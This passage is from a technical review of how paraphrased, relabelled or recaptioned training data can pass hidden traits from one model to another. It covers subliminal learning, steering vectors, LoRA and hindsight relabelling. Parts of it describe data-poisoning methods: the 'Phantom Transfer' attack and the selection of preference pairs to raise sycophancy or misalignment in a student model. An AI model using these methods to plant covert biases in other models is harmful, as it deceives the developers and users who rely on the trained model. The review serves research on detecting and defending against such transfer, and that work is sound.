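For each teacher, they then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples, about ten paraphrases per sentence. The prompt was the instruction plus the original sentence, and the answer was the paraphrase. After ten passes through the data, they asked each student 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal.

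| Animal | Untrained model | Neutral teacher's student | Animal-loving teacher's student | Gain over neutral, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 (12.3 to 25.9) |
| Eagle | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 (5.4 to 16.9) |
| Owl | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 (−1.1 to 8.2) |
| Elephant | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 (1.0 to 4.3) |
| Wolf | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 (0.3 to 4.0) |

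The gains for dolphins and eagles are large, and the gain for owls isn't statistically significant. The small gains for elephants and wolves are less certain than their intervals suggest, because the intervals measure variation between questions, not between training runs. Training on neutral paraphrases alone raised the figure for eagles by 5.3 points and for elephants by 2.8. Both increases are larger than the gain for either elephants or wolves. In an earlier draft, Gisler and colleagues also tested dogs and flies with a different paraphrasing instruction and found no significant effect.

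The next experiment used sentences that disparaged the teacher's animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, instead of harmless ones. The gain over the neutral teacher's student was 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about the same as with the harmless sentences. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the gain doesn't come from mentioning the animals often.

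Contradicting the preference did surprisingly little to block it. But the neutral teacher's student didn't turn against dolphins either, even after learning to write thousands of insults about them. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing puts little pressure on a model's preferences in either direction, and that opposing content might work better if the student were learning to express opinions.

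The comparison with a neutral teacher also doesn't rule out an effect of tone. Of the five animals, the untrained model named dolphins and eagles most often. If the animal-loving prompt changed the teacher's general tone, and that tone made students name popular animals more often, the result would look like a transferred preference. Comparing how often the dolphin-loving teacher's student and the eagle-loving teacher's student name each of the two animals would help separate these explanations.

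### What a fidelity check can miss

Gisler and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, score the dolphin and eagle paraphrases again. It rejected only 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. The researchers read the rejected paraphrases in which the animal-loving teachers had reworded insults. Seven about dolphins and two about eagles had softened or reversed the original, or 0.3 and 0.1 per cent of the accepted paraphrases. In one, a suggestion to move money out of dolphin budgets became a suggestion to spend more on dolphins.

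The teacher's preference would tend to produce errors like these, but they probably don't explain the result, because they were rare and the gain was just as large when the sentences contained no insults to soften. Still, both judges came from the same company as the teacher and may share its blind spots, and no human raters checked fidelity. Gisler and colleagues say they can't fully rule out subtle differences in meaning.

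The word counts are also inconclusive. The dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases used "enjoy" eight times and "your" 21 times, compared with once and twice, respectively, in the neutral ones. The difference could reflect a slightly warmer tone, but comparing thousands of words will produce some large ratios by chance, and several similar paraphrases of one sentence can inflate a count.

A fidelity judge evaluates one paraphrase at a time, but a preference may only be visible across many. Suppose 1,000 sentences can each be paraphrased with either of two equally good words. A neutral teacher uses the first word about 500 times, and a biased teacher uses it about 600 times. Every paraphrase is faithful, so the judge accepts them all. But the difference of 100 is about six times the standard deviation expected from chance, which is about 16, and a student trained on the biased teacher's paraphrases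 can learn the preference.

Such frequencies can carry a preference in number data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher used each number. In the small Pythia models, these random numbers produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect. In the larger OLMo models, they produced only 5 to 36 per cent, so the order and context of the numbers must also matter there.

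Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show why innocent-looking data can reveal the teacher's instructions. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt and s any other prompt. If the untrained model reads the teacher's data under prompt s, its average loss is

(the randomness of the teacher's own answers) + KL(answers under s* ‖ answers under s)

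The first term doesn't depend on s. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. The prompt that fits the data best is therefore the one that generated it.

Hu and colleagues built SALVE, a method that searches for this prompt. On number data from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of the 20 prompts it found named the teacher's animal. SALVE also identified the animal from datasets that had little effect on the student, so a developer who trained one test student and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the data was clean. Hu and colleagues didn't try SALVE on paraphrases, and it was much less reliable when the teacher's bias didn't come from a prompt.

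### A direction inside the model

Explanations of subliminal learning differ on whether the student must be closely related to the teacher. If the data contains traces of meaning, such as a warmer tone, any capable model could pick them up, but if it contains quirks of the teacher's internal workings, only a closely related model should respond to them.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, favour the second kind of explanation. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text, to push its behaviour in some direction. They calculate the teacher's vector as

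(average activation with the animal-loving prompt) − (average activation with a neutral prompt)

The student's vector, which is its average activation after training minus its average before, pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher generated data, students acquired almost none of the preference. The student did acquire the preference when they added the vector to the teacher instead of using the animal-loving prompt.

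On this account, a vector for loving cats makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which number comes next. Filters remove the mentions of cats but leave the unrelated choices. The easiest way for a student to imitate those choices is to learn the vector, so it also picks up the love of cats.

Blank and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B acquired a preference for tigers from a biased teacher's paraphrases of ordinary instruction data, so the effect that Gisler and colleagues found is not unique to GPT-4.1 nano. The theory may also explain why only some animal preferences transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the more that adding the vector directly made the model name an animal, the more strongly students acquired the preference (a correlation of 0.75). Undoing the student's change along the vector removed more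 than half of the preference but not all of it, so the vector explains only part of the effect.

The signal seems to be concentrated in relatively few tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces it to divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would continue the text differently. These made up about 5 to 18 per cent of tokens. In one test in *A balloon effect* (2026), training on only the 12 per cent of tokens that best revealed the teacher gave 1.17 times the usual transfer, and training on the rest gave 0.14 times. Blocking one route may not be enough, because students still differed according to their teacher when the researchers fixed the numbers and let the teacher choose only things like spacing and list length.

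### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that LoRA itself causes the effect.

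*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and it was too low for the smallest ranks. With a suitable learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA.

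Feng and colleagues suggest that LoRA strengthens the effect because it is a form of regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its data and so favours simple changes. Penalising the size of the weight changes also strengthened transfer. This fits the steering-vector account, since adding one vector is a simple change.

A student that saw the same 10,000 examples 40 times acquired less of the preference, in most cases, than one that saw 25,800 different examples twice. This matters for rewriters because they can produce huge quantities of new text. Gisler and colleagues used only 1,000 original sentences and expect that more varied ones might increase the effect. LoRA's contribution to their result is unknown because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

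### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues originally held that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both started from the same weights. Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters by varying one thing at a time in small models. For each pair, they counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than any control student's.

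| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

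All of these shares are well above chance. The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but is far stronger with one. The medians exclude students that showed no clear effect, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller than it appears in the table.

Transfer between model families can be much stronger when the data is ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that works whichever model writes the data and whichever model learns from it. A teacher model with a preference for some target answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that refers to that target. The attack still works when another model paraphrases every example.

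Feng and colleagues note that later work found faint traces of the preference in this data, and people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. That would explain both results, because any model can learn from meaning, and a faithful paraphrase preserves it. An unbiased rewriter can therefore also pass on a bias that was already in the text it received.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. The signal in number data is mostly specific to one model and its close relatives, while everyday answers keep enough meaning after filtering to affect models from other families. The paraphrases that Gisler and colleagues used could contain either kind of signal. The strict filters and the equal gains from insults suggest the model-specific kind, but nobody has trained a student from another family on those paraphrases, which would be the clearest test.

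Transfer is unreliable even within one model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a prompt-induced preference passed clearly through numbers in only one of four models. But the effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a control student stayed at 26.6 per cent accuracy. Gisler and colleagues tested only animal preferences with paraphrases, but Blank and colleagues cite an earlier study on transmitting misalignment through paraphrases.

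### Whether inoculation helps

Tan and colleagues tried inoculation prompts on number data. GPT-4.1 named owls as its favourite animal about 10 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher. Putting "You really love owls" before the training examples prevented the increase, as did a prompt saying that the model hated owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not.

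Tan and colleagues removed the bird prompt too, and the preference for owls still appeared, so mentioning owls made a difference. The bird prompt is a useful control because Nief and colleagues found that a transferred preference often fades when the system prompt at test time differs from the one in training, which means that removing any fixed prompt could have worked as inoculation.

This protection is hard to use in practice because a developer who can name only the general category of a suspected bias may get no benefit from it. A method such as SALVE might identify the specific bias, but no experiment has combined it with this protection. Tan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and they didn't test paraphrases.

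### When the paraphrase is only the context

The main limit of the paraphrase experiment is that the student learned to write the paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues computed the loss on the answers only, so training minimised

−log p(paraphrase | instruction, original sentence)

When a rewriter supplies contexts, training instead minimises

−log p(response | rewritten prompt)

In the first case, the student's loss falls whenever it imitates the teacher's word choices, and learning the teacher's steering vector helps it do that. In the second case, someone else wrote the response, so learning the rewriter's vector wouldn't make it more likely unless it happened to share the rewriter's bias. The proof by Cloud and colleagues doesn't apply to the second case, since it concerns training on the teacher's outputs.

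Training with a faintly biased context might even make the student less biased. If the prompt contains traces of a love of dolphins and the response is ordinary, training could teach the model to ignore those traces, or the prompt could act as a weak inoculation. This is speculation, and no published experiment seems to have trained a student with a biased model's paraphrases only as context.

The closest experiments vary the prompt but keep the biased teacher's outputs. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed transfer. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under that prompt, 19.9 per cent under a ChatGPT prompt and 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Context therefore affects where a transferred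 preference appears, but these studies don't show that context alone can transmit a preference.

The danger could return in two ways. One is to compute the loss on every token, as some inoculation experiments have done, which would again train the student to write the paraphrases.

The other is selection. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could shift a student's behaviour just by choosing which of two answers was better. Hu and colleagues used a related method, in which a model with a biasing prompt s scores existing pairs of responses to a request x by

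[log p(better | x, s) − log p(worse | x, s)] − [log p(better | x) − log p(worse | x)]

The score is high when the biasing prompt makes the model favour the better response more than it otherwise would. A small OLMo model, which had written none of the training data, was used to pick 25,000 pairs with high scores for either sycophancy or misalignment from a set of 740,000. Training on the chosen pairs increased the intended trait in all five models tested, four of which were unrelated to the OLMo model.

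A rewriter that decides which responses get an inoculation prompt also selects which responses the trained model learns to give under ordinary prompts. A rewriter with a slight preference for flattery might leave more of the flattering responses under ordinary prompts. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, who deliberately kept only about 3 per cent of the pairs.

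Testing the context route directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a fixed set of neutral responses, have a dolphin-loving model and a neutral model each paraphrase the prompts, and train a student on each version with the loss computed only on the responses. If the two students named dolphins equally often, a second run could also let each model choose which responses to inoculate, to measure the effect of selection.

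## Training on instructions written after the fact

In some training systems, a rewriter takes an existing output, either a model's actions or a text that a person wrote, and writes an instruction that the output would satisfy. The trained model learns when to produce that output entirely from this instruction. Because the rewriter has read the output, its mistakes can easily depend on what the output contains, as they did in the flattery example.

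Hindsight relabelling comes from robotics. A 2017 method called hindsight experience replay trains a robot on a failed attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal. The method needs no language because the goal is a state.

### A script as the rewriter

Zhang, Liu and colleagues brought this idea to language models in 2023, using reasoning problems with known answers. Each round of their training had four steps:

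1. The model receives a problem with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and samples an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
4. The model trains on its answer under the corrected instruction, and the next round starts from the updated model.

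A wrong answer therefore follows a prompt that asks for one, much as an example of cheating follows an inoculation prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a second loss to stop the model from ignoring the instruction. This loss is low when an answer is more probable under its own instruction and problem than under those of other examples. Across 12 tasks, the trained model averaged 68 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for a model trained only on its correct answers.

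This script makes no labelling mistakes as long as the answer key is right, but it has only two instructions to choose from. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) also uses a mechanical rule, changing the target in an arithmetic prompt to the result the model reached. A script has no suitable instruction when an agent does something nobody anticipated, so recent systems use a model to write one.

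### Listing every goal an agent reached

In *Spinning Straw into Gold*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their method Hindsight Supervised Learning. They test it mainly on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In one example, an agent that is supposed to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet puts a mug in the fridge instead. The rewriter turns this failure into a correct example of putting a mug in a fridge.

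The rewriter, Llama-3.3-70B, receives the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and descriptions of six permitted kinds of goal. It tracks the agent's location and what the agent is carrying after each step, and records each goal when the agent completes it. The method pairs each goal with the part of the run that led up to it. It does the same for successful runs, because an agent may complete other goals on the way.

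The agent is a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. Trained only on expert demonstrations, it completed 78 per cent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, and adding relabelled runs raised that to 98 per cent. The 70B model completed only 21 per cent when it acted as the agent itself, so recognising what an agent has done seems to be much easier than doing it. The gains were smaller on a crafting game (5 points) and a shopping site (3 points), where runs contain fewer unplanned goals.

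Li, Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the rewriter's relabelled examples by hand and found 180 correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 85 to 94 per cent. In one mistake, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside, and the rewriter described the run as putting a cool tomato in the fridge. An agent trained on many such examples would learn to stop before finishing the task.

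The check could easily miss a blind spot in a rare type of goal. Less than 5 per cent of the relabelled examples had the goal of examining an object under a lamp, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than ten of them on average.

Even a correct instruction can come with a poor demonstration, since the agent was trying to do something else and may have wandered about. The rewriter therefore also marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and training skips the loss on irrelevant actions. The method also samples some examples more often than others, in proportion to

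(n/T)^0.8 × n

where T is the number of actions in the example and n is the number of relevant ones. With six relevant actions, an example of 10 actions has a weight of about 4.0 and one of 30 actions has a weight of about 1.7. The formula favours efficient examples of longer tasks, because easy goals would otherwise dominate.

The table shows success rates in unfamiliar rooms when Li, Wu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time.

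| | 800 expert demonstrations | All demonstrations (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| Equal weights | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Loss on irrelevant actions included | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| Only the final goal of failed runs | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| No relabelled runs | 55.2% | 78.4% |

Including the irrelevant actions removed nearly all the benefit when there were few demonstrations, although the instructions were the same. Relabelling only failures helped at first, but with all the demonstrations it did worse than no relabelling. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often and so supplies fewer examples, but that explains only why the gain would shrink, not why relabelling would do harm. The few remaining failures may have been unrepresentative, or the loss may be partly chance, since repeated runs of ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 4 points.

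The agent's behaviour also determines which instructions the rewriter can write. Simple placing tasks and two-object placing tasks were about equally common in the original data, but the relabelled data had twice as many of the simple ones. The agent trained with 800 demonstrations completed every simple placing task but only 55 per cent of the tasks that involved examining an object. Even a perfect rewriter would leave the data imbalanced, because it can only describe what the agent did.

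Li, Wu and colleagues also warn that an agent's unintended goals may be worthless or malicious. If an agent accidentally deletes a user's files, an accurate rewriter would produce a request to delete them, and training would teach the agent to comply with such requests. They suggest using a separate safety model to filter out such goals.

### Relabelling robot attempts from video

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* has a harder relabelling problem, because its rewriter has to work out from video what a robot did. The trained model is a robot controller that takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. It learns by GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same instruction. Each attempt's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

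(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the controller learns nothing.

For any group of eight attempts with an average reward below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt at random and gives its video and a list of objects in the scene to a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text). The model first checks whether the gripper touched anything. If not, it outputs "Nothing" and the method discards the attempt. Otherwise it writes an instruction of under 20 words, such as one to put the tape in the bowl. In a second query, the same model checks whether each of the eight attempts fulfilled the new instruction. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for unsure.

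The prompt also contains the original instruction, with a warning that the robot may have done something else. Including the original instruction could make the model more likely to interpret an accidental movement as a partial success at that task, though the paper doesn't test this.

On a physical robot, GRPO with relabelling raised the success rate at putting a green container in a bowl from 0 to 56 per cent after 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent for GRPO alone. Each method had only one training run. The original controller often grabbed the tape regardless of the instruction. Ordinary GRPO treats that only as a failure, whereas relabelling also teaches the controller which instruction the movement fits.

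The paper doesn't report how often the new instructions are wrong. Its evidence is indirect and comes from changing parts of the method:

- Removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the gains.
- Random rewards gave little improvement, as did rewording the original instruction or rescoring the attempts without changing the instruction.
- A vision-language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion kept most of the gains.
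- Shuffling the new instructions between groups, with the attempts and rewards unchanged, cut success at closing a microwave from 94 per cent to zero.

The shuffling experiment shows that the instructions must match the behaviour, but not how many mistakes, or what kinds, training can tolerate. The method also caps the total contribution of relabelled attempts so that a few extreme values can't dominate training. This limits the size of each update, but a small error that recurs in every update can still add up.

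Another weakness is that the same model writes the instruction and judges the attempts. If it mistakes hovering over a mug for touching it, it may make that mistake in both roles. In *AgentHER*, Ding used models from two companies for these roles. On the main tests, agents trained this way scored about half a point higher in success than those trained with one model in both roles, and 0.8 to 1.6 points higher than those trained without a second judge. The second judge and a filter for seriously flawed runs together produced the drop in invalid requests described earlier. A fallback rule could still admit some requests that the second judge had not approved.

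Ding gives a lower bound on the expected benefit of relabelling:

p × Δ − (1 − p) × ε

Here p is the share of relabels that are valid, Δ is the gain if all relabels were valid, and ε is a limit on the harm from one bad pair. With 2.9 per cent of relabels invalid, the share Ding measured after these checks, the bound stays positive as long as ε is less than about 33 times Δ. But the bound uses a single number for performance, so it can't show harm concentrated in one kind of request.

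Whether an attempt fulfilled an instruction can be judged without another language model. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabelled attempts in a survival game. They noted that the rewriter sometimes proposed inaccurate instructions because it lacked knowledge of the game or had trouble with long records. They added instructions from hand-written rules and counted an instruction as fulfilled only when its numerical representation was close enough to that of an event in the game. But closeness in meaning doesn't prove success, since a failed attempt to build a table may still resemble the instruction to build one.

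### Instructions for texts that already exist

In instruction backtranslation, a model writes instructions for human-written text that never had any, and the text serves as the answer. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) began with 3,200 instructions and answers written by people. They trained one copy of a LLaMA model to predict the instruction from the answer, then used it to write instructions for 502,133 web passages, giving it only the passage each time. They trained another copy to predict the answer from the instruction, and had it rate each new pair from 1 to 5. An improved version, trained on the best pairs, then rated them all again. The final set contained the 41,821 highest-rated pairs.

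Training on unselected pairs didn't make the model better at following instructions, however many it saw, but adding more selected pairs kept improving it. According to Li, Yu and colleagues, this is because many web passages make poor answers and many of the generated instructions are inaccurate. In one example, the passage is a sports coaching company's description of its programmes, and the rewriter produced a question from the company's owner about what to put in materials for parents. The passage could be part of those materials, but it doesn't answer the question.

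To test the selection, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs, of which a fifth were high quality.

| Selecting model | Share of selected pairs that were good | Share of good pairs selected |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 44% | 9% |
| Second version | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

The second version selected about 42 of the 250 pairs, and only about 22 of those were good. This was still much better than random selection, in which 20 per cent of the pairs would have been good, and the selected data improved the model. Training on a set can therefore help even when nearly half of its pairs fall short, at least as judged by general answer quality.

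It is less clear what the bad half had in common. The rewriter and the selector were trained from the same base model on the same 3,200 examples, so they could share weaknesses that lead the selector to rate the rewriter's mistakes highly. The selector may also favor certain kinds of text, such as short instructions. The selected instructions averaged 115 characters, compared with 352 for all candidates. Short instructions may have been better, but a selector that rated every short instruction highly would produce the same difference in length.

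A judge of general quality can also miss factual errors. Li, Yu and colleagues present one answer as an improvement in mathematical reasoning, although it gives the speed of someone who jogs six miles in 45 minutes as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

They also used system prompts to mark where each training example came from. They used one to request an AI assistant's style for human-written examples, and another to request knowledge from a web search for web examples. Using both prompts together at test time gave the best results, while using the assistant prompt alone tended to produce safer answers to 30 sensitive requests. Labeling the source can therefore help a model keep two kinds of data apart, even when nobody has checked the individual instructions.

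In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the generated instructions but also had Llama-2-70B-chat rewrite the web passages into better answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training data | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs | 71.7% | 87.4% |
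| Rewritten answers, no selection | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Selected pairs with rewritten answers | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than selection, probably because it could repair a mismatched pair instead of discarding it. But it also meant that the trained model learned to produce the rewriter's words. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten answers scored 0.34 against the chat model's own answers to the same instructions, while the original passages scored 0.03. The trained models were also Llama-2 models, and the experiments on subliminal learning found the strongest transfer between closely related models. Nguyen and colleagues measured answer quality, so their results don't show whether the trained models picked up any unwanted traits along with the style.

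### When every instruction is true

Relabelled data can be biased even if the rewriter never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent can answer a question by looking up the answer, which always works, or by guessing, which works one time in ten. The agent guesses in 90 of 100 attempts, and the rewriter labels every correct attempt with the instruction to give a correct answer.

| | A: look it up | B: guess |
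|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 90 |
| Correct answers | 10 | 9 |
| Share of the examples labelled "give a correct answer" | 53% | 47% |

All 19 labels are true. But a model that imitates these examples will guess 47 per cent of the time when a user asks for a correct answer. This is selection on luck. The data includes the nine guesses that happened to work, while the 81 that failed are missing or appear under another instruction. It therefore shows how often the agent had guessed when it was right, which differs from how likely a guess is to be right. In symbols, it shows p(B | success), which is

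p(B) × p(success | B) / p(success) = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

In this example, training still raises the agent's success rate from 19 to about 57 per cent, and repeating the process would soon make guessing rare. But the bias can persist when there are several possible goals. Suppose there are ten goals, each with its own reliable method, and B reaches one of the ten at random. The agent makes 100 attempts at each goal and uses B in 90 of them. The reliable methods produce 10 successes per goal, and the 900 attempts with B add another 90 to each. If the rewriter labels every attempt with the goal it reached, B accounts for 90 per cent of the examples for every goal. An agent that imitates these examples will still use B in 90 per cent of its attempts, however often it repeats the process.

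Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove a similar result for hindsight experience replay in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. They add an action that sends the agent to a random place and leaves it stuck there. Relabelling each jump's goal as the place where the agent landed makes the jump look like a good way to get there. The method then overestimates the value of jumping for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to jump every time.

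They also prove that the bias disappears when the agent's situation and action determine what happens next, provided that every goal is reachable from every starting point. An action that reaches a goal will then reach it again from the same situation. Many instructions about text are similar. For example, whether a poem has 14 lines depends only on the poem. Luck matters when success depends on something the agent didn't know or control, such as the right answer to a question, a changing website or an unreliable software test.

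The filters described above don't remove this bias. A second judge would approve the lucky guess, because the answer is correct. In Hindsight Supervised Learning, a guess would count as relevant to the goal, and the weights could even favour it over a long search with many irrelevant steps. Li, Wu and colleagues do include the problem in their theory. Their upper limit on the agent's distance from an ideal agent contains the term

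2(T − 1) × δ

where T is the maximum number of steps and δ measures how far the relabelled actions are from ideal ones. In a task of 40 steps, the multiplier is 78, so a δ of 0.013 already pushes the limit above 1, the largest distance possible. For the single choice between looking up and guessing, the equivalent of δ is 0.47.

One correction gives less weight to actions that appear often only because the agent tries them often. In the two-method example, dividing each success by the frequency of its method gives A a total of 10/0.1 = 100 and B a total of 9/0.9 = 10. This reduces guessing's share of the data from 47 to 9 per cent. *USHER* (2022) derives a more general correction of this type, called importance sampling, for hindsight experience replay. The correction raised success rates in a range of environments that involve chance.

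Such weights can become unstable in long tasks. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* tested an exact correction for the change of instruction, which multiplies the probability ratios from every step so far. The median product was about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the largest tenth of the products carried 69 per cent of the total weight. Training with this correction did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the method uses only the ratio for the current step, which is slightly biased but much more stable.

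Blier and Ollivier's solution is an algorithm that credits an action for the goal it reached, but also updates its estimate for a goal chosen independently of the outcome, so failures count as well as successes. The estimates are unbiased but vary more, and in environments without randomness the algorithm is less efficient than the original method.

Scoring all eight attempts under the new instruction, as the robot method does, also brings back some failures. But at least one attempt always counts as a success, because the instruction describes something that one of the eight did. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of a particular outcome, the group's expected success rate is (1 + 7 × 0.1)/8, or about 21 per cent, twice the true rate. Including failures still seems useful. The researchers adapted the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which imitates every relabelled attempt, to their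 robot tasks. It reached 1.5 per cent success after 20 training steps, compared with 22.8 per cent for ordinary GRPO and 29.1 per cent for the new method. The methods differ in other ways, so luck may explain only part of the gap.

A rewriter could also reduce the bias by describing how the agent succeeded. If it labelled the nine lucky answers as guesses, the trained model would learn to guess when someone asks for a guess. This works only if the record of the attempt shows which method the agent used. A rewriter that receives only the final answer can't distinguish a guess from a fact the agent looked up.

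## Image models trained on machine-written captions

Recaptioning is the counterpart of instruction backtranslation for pictures, with a captioning model (a captioner) as the rewriter.

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise ε to an image, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy image z, the noise level t and the caption c. Training lowers the average of

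‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the model's prediction. The caption is only an input here, whereas a captioner trained on the same pairs learns to produce it. Studies of caption errors have used both kinds of model, but only the generators are a direct parallel to prompt rewriting.

### The first recaptioned generators

Captions collected from the web often come from alt text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. A portrait's alt text may name only the sitter and photographer, without describing the clothes, pose or background. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) tested whether better captions would improve an image generator. They fine-tuned a captioning model on 100 images with human-written captions, used it to recaption 10 million images, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on the result. They gave a control model the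 same amount of training on the same images with their original alt text.

The recaptioned model drew the requested objects 84 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the control, and scored 62 against 57 for placing them correctly. Its FID, which measures how much generated images as a group differ from real ones, was 14.8 against 17.5 (lower is better). Human raters judged that 48 per cent of its images followed the prompt, compared with 33 per cent of the control's. The prompts came from COCO, a standard set of photographs of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The two models differed only in their captions, so this is good evidence that the captions caused the gains.

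*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did the same for its generator DALL-E 3, also in 2023. They trained a captioner to describe backgrounds, colours and visible text as well as the main subject. They then compared otherwise identical generators trained on original captions and on 95 per cent machine captions, scoring the images with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. Training on machine captions improved the scores slightly when the prompts were human-written and much more when they were machine-written.

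### Captioning errors that reached the images

Betker and colleagues trace two of DALL-E 3's weaknesses to its captioner. They say DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind" because the captioner did not reliably state where objects were. The captioner also invented species names for drawings of plants and pictures of birds, sometimes when the drawing contained the correct name. They say this made DALL-E 3 unreliable at drawing species by name, and they show a failed attempt at a plant called *Arum dioscoridis*.

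They didn't train a second generator on corrected captions, so these causal links are their interpretation. The case is weaker for position, because generators trained on alt text were also bad at placing objects. Machine captions improved placement in the experiment by Segalis and colleagues, though a captioner can be better than alt text and still be unreliable.

The case is stronger for names, because alt text often contains the correct one. In an example from Segalis and colleagues, the alt text identified a motorcycle as a 2013 Ducati Monster. Their captioner's short caption had the wrong make, Benelli, and its long caption described the colours but gave no make. By the mixture formula, a generator asked for a Benelli will draw the motorcycles labelled Benelli in its training data, including this Ducati.

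Rare names are especially easy to corrupt. In an invented example, a dataset has 100 pictures of one plant species, and training uses the original caption 5 per cent of the time and a machine caption otherwise. Each pass through the data then pairs the correct name with a correct picture about five times. If the captioner never recognises the species but gives its name to five pictures of other plants, about half of the pictures paired with that name in training are wrong. Those five errors would not noticeably change the captioner's average accuracy.

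### Wrong details and missing details

Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, measured the effect of caption errors by inserting them. They began with about 8,000 images that people had described in detail, as a whole and region by region. A language model made faulty versions of the sentences by changing details or reordering words. Most of a faulty sentence usually remained true. Cheng and colleagues varied the share of correct sentences and the number of region descriptions, and fine-tuned an image generator on each combination. The table shows average scores on a benchmark that tests whether each object has the right colour, shape, texture and position.

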